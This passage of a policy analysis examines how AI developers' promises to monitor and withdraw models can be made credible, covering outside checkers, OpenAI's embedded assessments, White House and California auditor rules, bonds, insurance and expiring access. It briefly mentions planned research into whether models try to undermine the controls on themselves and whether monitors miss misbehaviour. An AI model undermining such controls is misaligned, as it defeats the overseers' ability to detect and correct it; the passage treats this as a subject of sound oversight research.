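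Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several later, more specific cases that the Midas Project has tracked. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

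In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further tests had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

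The Midas Project campaigns on this issue, and Google's reply may be accurate. But in both cases, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the company interpreted its own rule when it already had a model to release. A monitoring promise should therefore name someone outside the company to decide what it means.

### What a checker needs to see

To confirm a monitoring promise, an outside checker has to examine the company as well as its model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the model and just as much on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment and how it responds to a warning.

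The checker needs access to the monitoring logs and must itself choose which ones to read. If the developer chooses, it can leave out the sessions that its monitor missed. The checker should also plant its own test cases without warning the staff who handle alerts. This tests both the monitor and the staff, since a tired employee may close an alert about a dangerous conversation.

The outside checker should choose the day of a live rollback drill and time the rollback, because a written plan can't show whether the developer can carry one out.

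Records of past decisions are the best evidence of whether the developer will act. They should cover every serious alert, most importantly those that staff dismissed, and state what staff decided, why, and how long they took. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop suspicious activity that a monitoring tool had flagged, and a checker reading that record might have disagreed. A developer that has never found a serious defect has no such record, so the checker could instead give managers an invented finding and see what they decide, although the managers would know that no revenue was at stake.

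Outside checks on a developer's monitoring are possible. In a three-week exercise described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), two outsiders had access to OpenAI's code, interviewed about a dozen of its staff, and found several new weaknesses in its internal monitoring.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations whose staff will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

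Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI could detect such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. It has also provisionally agreed to test the monitors again. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation.

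The terms give OpenAI considerable control. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-like access.

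But the assessors have some protection. Transluce has editorial control over its report and will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how far to trust its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research as saying that OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

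Conflicts of interest vary among the four. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its project seems closer to consulting than to an audit. OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. An assessor that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to avoid annoying its host. Transluce, for example, expects to return in early 2027 with broader access.

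NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships.

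The assessments improve on testing a finished model from outside. But they focus on training and on use inside OpenAI, and none of the announced plans seems to include a rollback drill. We can therefore learn something from them about how well OpenAI detects misbehaviour, but very little about whether it would withdraw a model from paying customers.

### Whether staff can speak to assessors

Employees often know about weaknesses that no document mentions. If someone at OpenAI who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can also ask to speak to other staff. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

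These rules matter more because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers shortly before the programme began. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

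The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak".

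OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. An employee can have permission to talk to an assessor and still reveal something they shouldn't, and a company that has just had a security failure has good reason to protect information. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) sees the dismissals as a warning about self-policing, but Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral.

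Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor about a fault. OpenAI could reduce this fear with a written rule that lists what staff can discuss with each assessor and protects anyone who follows it in good faith. Somebody other than the employee's managers should settle disputes about the rule. The assessor should also be able to choose whom to interview, since a developer could otherwise approve only the people least likely to criticise it.

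### Auditors under the White House accord and in California

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company has to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

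The accord is still voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor in December, give it little access and still meet the deadline. The promise on board oversight is even weaker, because each company only "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation.

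California's legislature has passed two bills about AI auditors. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and would set rules on their independence and transparency. Lehane announced OpenAI's support for both bills on 9 September 2026, when they were on their way to Governor Gavin Newsom. As Lehane describes them, the bills would make it easier to find a trustworthy auditor but wouldn't require a developer to hire one.

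Even an independent auditor can only check a company against a standard. Gallagher notes that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to satisfy California's SB 53, and that an audit against it would probably find full compliance. In financial auditing, a separate board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees that board. AI has no equivalent yet, so an auditor who checks a vague monitoring promise may confirm only that the company did what it promised, even if the promise required almost nothing.

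### Promises backed by a stake

An auditor who finds a broken promise can report it, but the developer may still prefer to keep selling the model. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why people sometimes benefit from limiting their own choices. One of his examples is a company's "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because nobody would believe its promises.

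Oliver Williamson applied a similar idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). Suppose a supplier has to buy special equipment to serve one customer, who may later cancel. The customer can reassure the supplier by handing over a "hostage", something valuable that the customer loses if it cancels without good reason. But the supplier may then provoke a cancellation to keep the hostage. Williamson therefore preferred hostages that are worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder.

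An AI developer could put several kinds of stake behind its promise.

| Stake | What happens if the developer breaks its promise | Use for AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | It loses money that somebody else holds | Only an idea |
| Insurance conditional on monitoring | It loses its cover | Insurers cover some AI failures, but no known policy depends on a promise to withdraw |
| Third-party authority | Somebody else withdraws the model | Partly tried, through a board committee at OpenAI |
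| Expiring access | The model goes offline by default | Models have retirement dates, but none is known to depend on a safety test |

### How large a bond has to be

A bond works if the developer expects to lose more by breaking its promise than it gains. If the developer would gain G and has a probability d of being caught, the bond has to be larger than G / d.

The hypothetical developer that found a defect in its model would save $80 million by leaving the model available. Suppose an outside assessor, whose findings stay confidential, would discover the breach half the time. The bond must then exceed $80 million / 0.5 = $160 million, twice the amount needed if discovery were certain. If the assessor would discover only one breach in ten, the bond must exceed $800 million.

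An assessor's right to publish its findings can matter more than a large bond. This developer would withdraw the model even without the bond if the chance of public exposure were above 39 per cent.

For a developer that keeps its promise, a bond costs much less than its face value. If the developer could earn 6 percentage points more a year by investing the $160 million elsewhere, the bond costs it $9.6 million a year. A 2 per cent chance of losing the bond by mistake adds an expected $3.2 million. Both are small compared with the $240 million this developer gains by releasing a sound model 12 weeks early. But a small company might not have $160 million to set aside, so a fixed bond would favour large ones.

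The bond also has to grow with the product. If the cost of withdrawal doubles to $700 million while the expected penalties stay the same, breaking the promise saves $430 million, and the bond has to exceed $860 million.

Deadlines are easier to enforce because anyone can see that a promised test report is late. A developer could lose part of its bond for each week of delay, with the weekly penalty set higher than what it gains by delaying that week. This works better than taking the whole bond on the first day, because the developer would then have no further reason to hurry. The agreement also has to specify the test, or the developer could meet the deadline by running an easier one.

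Coal mining shows why someone other than the company should hold the money that backs its promise. Since 1977, US law has required mining companies to guarantee that they will restore the land, usually with a bond. Some states let large companies rely on their own financial strength instead, and several of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

### Insurance that depends on monitoring

Insurers have long inspected what they insure. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to customers' boilers because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for one. An AI insurer could check a developer's monitoring and raise the premium or cancel the coverage if the catch rate fell. Munich Re has sold insurance against the poor performance of AI systems since 2018, so part of this market already exists.

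Ordinary liability insurance could weaken a monitoring promise. The hypothetical developer faces $400 million in liability if the public finds out about the defect. If an insurer pays that, the expected cost of keeping the model available falls from $270 million to $150 million, and the amount the developer saves by breaking its promise rises from $80 million to $200 million. The policy therefore has to exclude harm that the developer allows after it knows about a defect.

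Insurers also pay only when somebody makes a claim, so they have little reason to look for harms that victims can't trace to the model, such as a small bias in hiring. No insurer could cover the losses from a large enough catastrophe.

### Giving someone else the decision

The developer can also let someone else decide when to withdraw a model. This removes the time inconsistency if that person doesn't share in the revenue. They would need the same alerts as the developer's staff, a deputy who is always available, and engineers instructed to carry out their decisions.

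OpenAI has accepted some constraints of this kind. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions when they allowed the company to restructure. One requires its directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. According to Delaware's statement of October 2025, the company's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures up to and including halting a model's release. It is less clear that this power covers a model already in use.

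The committee also isn't fully independent, because it is part of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, only two of the foundation's 11 board members don't also sit on the company's board. One of the two is Zico Kolter, who chaired the committee when the states reached the agreement, so the overlap may affect the committee less than the board as a whole.

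Governments have also intervened without a developer's advance agreement. Anthropic disabled two models in June 2026 after a government order. The Trump administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next release that month, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A government may restrict a model for reasons unrelated to the harm the developer promised to watch for, or leave a harmful model alone because the government relies on it.

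An outsider could also be too cautious. Someone who takes the blame for every harm but gets no credit for a model's benefits has a reason to withdraw it at the first doubtful sign of harm. The developer could let that person restrict a feature immediately but require a second opinion before withdrawing the model entirely.

### Access that ends unless somebody renews it

With expiring access, a model goes offline on a fixed date unless it has passed the remaining tests. The European Union has a similar system for approving medicines early. Its conditional marketing authorisation lasts one year, and the company has to apply to renew it.

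In the worked example on early release, a defective model does 100 units of harm a week and the remaining tests take 12 weeks. If access ends after 12 weeks unless the model passes, it does 1,200 units of harm, and users lose another 50 when it goes offline. The total of 1,250 is well below the limit of 2,280, so early release is worthwhile even if the developer would never have withdrawn the model voluntarily. If users lose 1,000 instead of 50, the total is 2,200, still just below the limit. The deadline doesn't help with irreversible harm, which can happen on the first day.

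The result depends on nobody extending the deadline. One 12-week extension raises the smaller total to 2,450, and early release is no longer worthwhile. When the deadline arrives, customers will be asking for more time, and the developer will have reasons why the tests are late. An independent body should therefore decide on renewal, because the end date would do little to limit a developer that could renew its own model. The original agreement should specify what would justify an extension.

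### Gaming the trigger

Any stake gives somebody a reason to influence the finding that triggers it, and the developer has a reason to avoid that finding. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a bond of $160 million would add to the pressure, so the people who judge whether a trigger has occurred shouldn't work for the developer.

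Other people may want to trigger the penalty. A competitor could organise complaints if forfeiting a bond depended on the number of user complaints, and an assessor that received the money would profit from finding a breach. On Williamson's advice, the money should go to someone with no influence over the finding, such as a fund for injured users. The penalty should also depend only on cases the assessor has verified.
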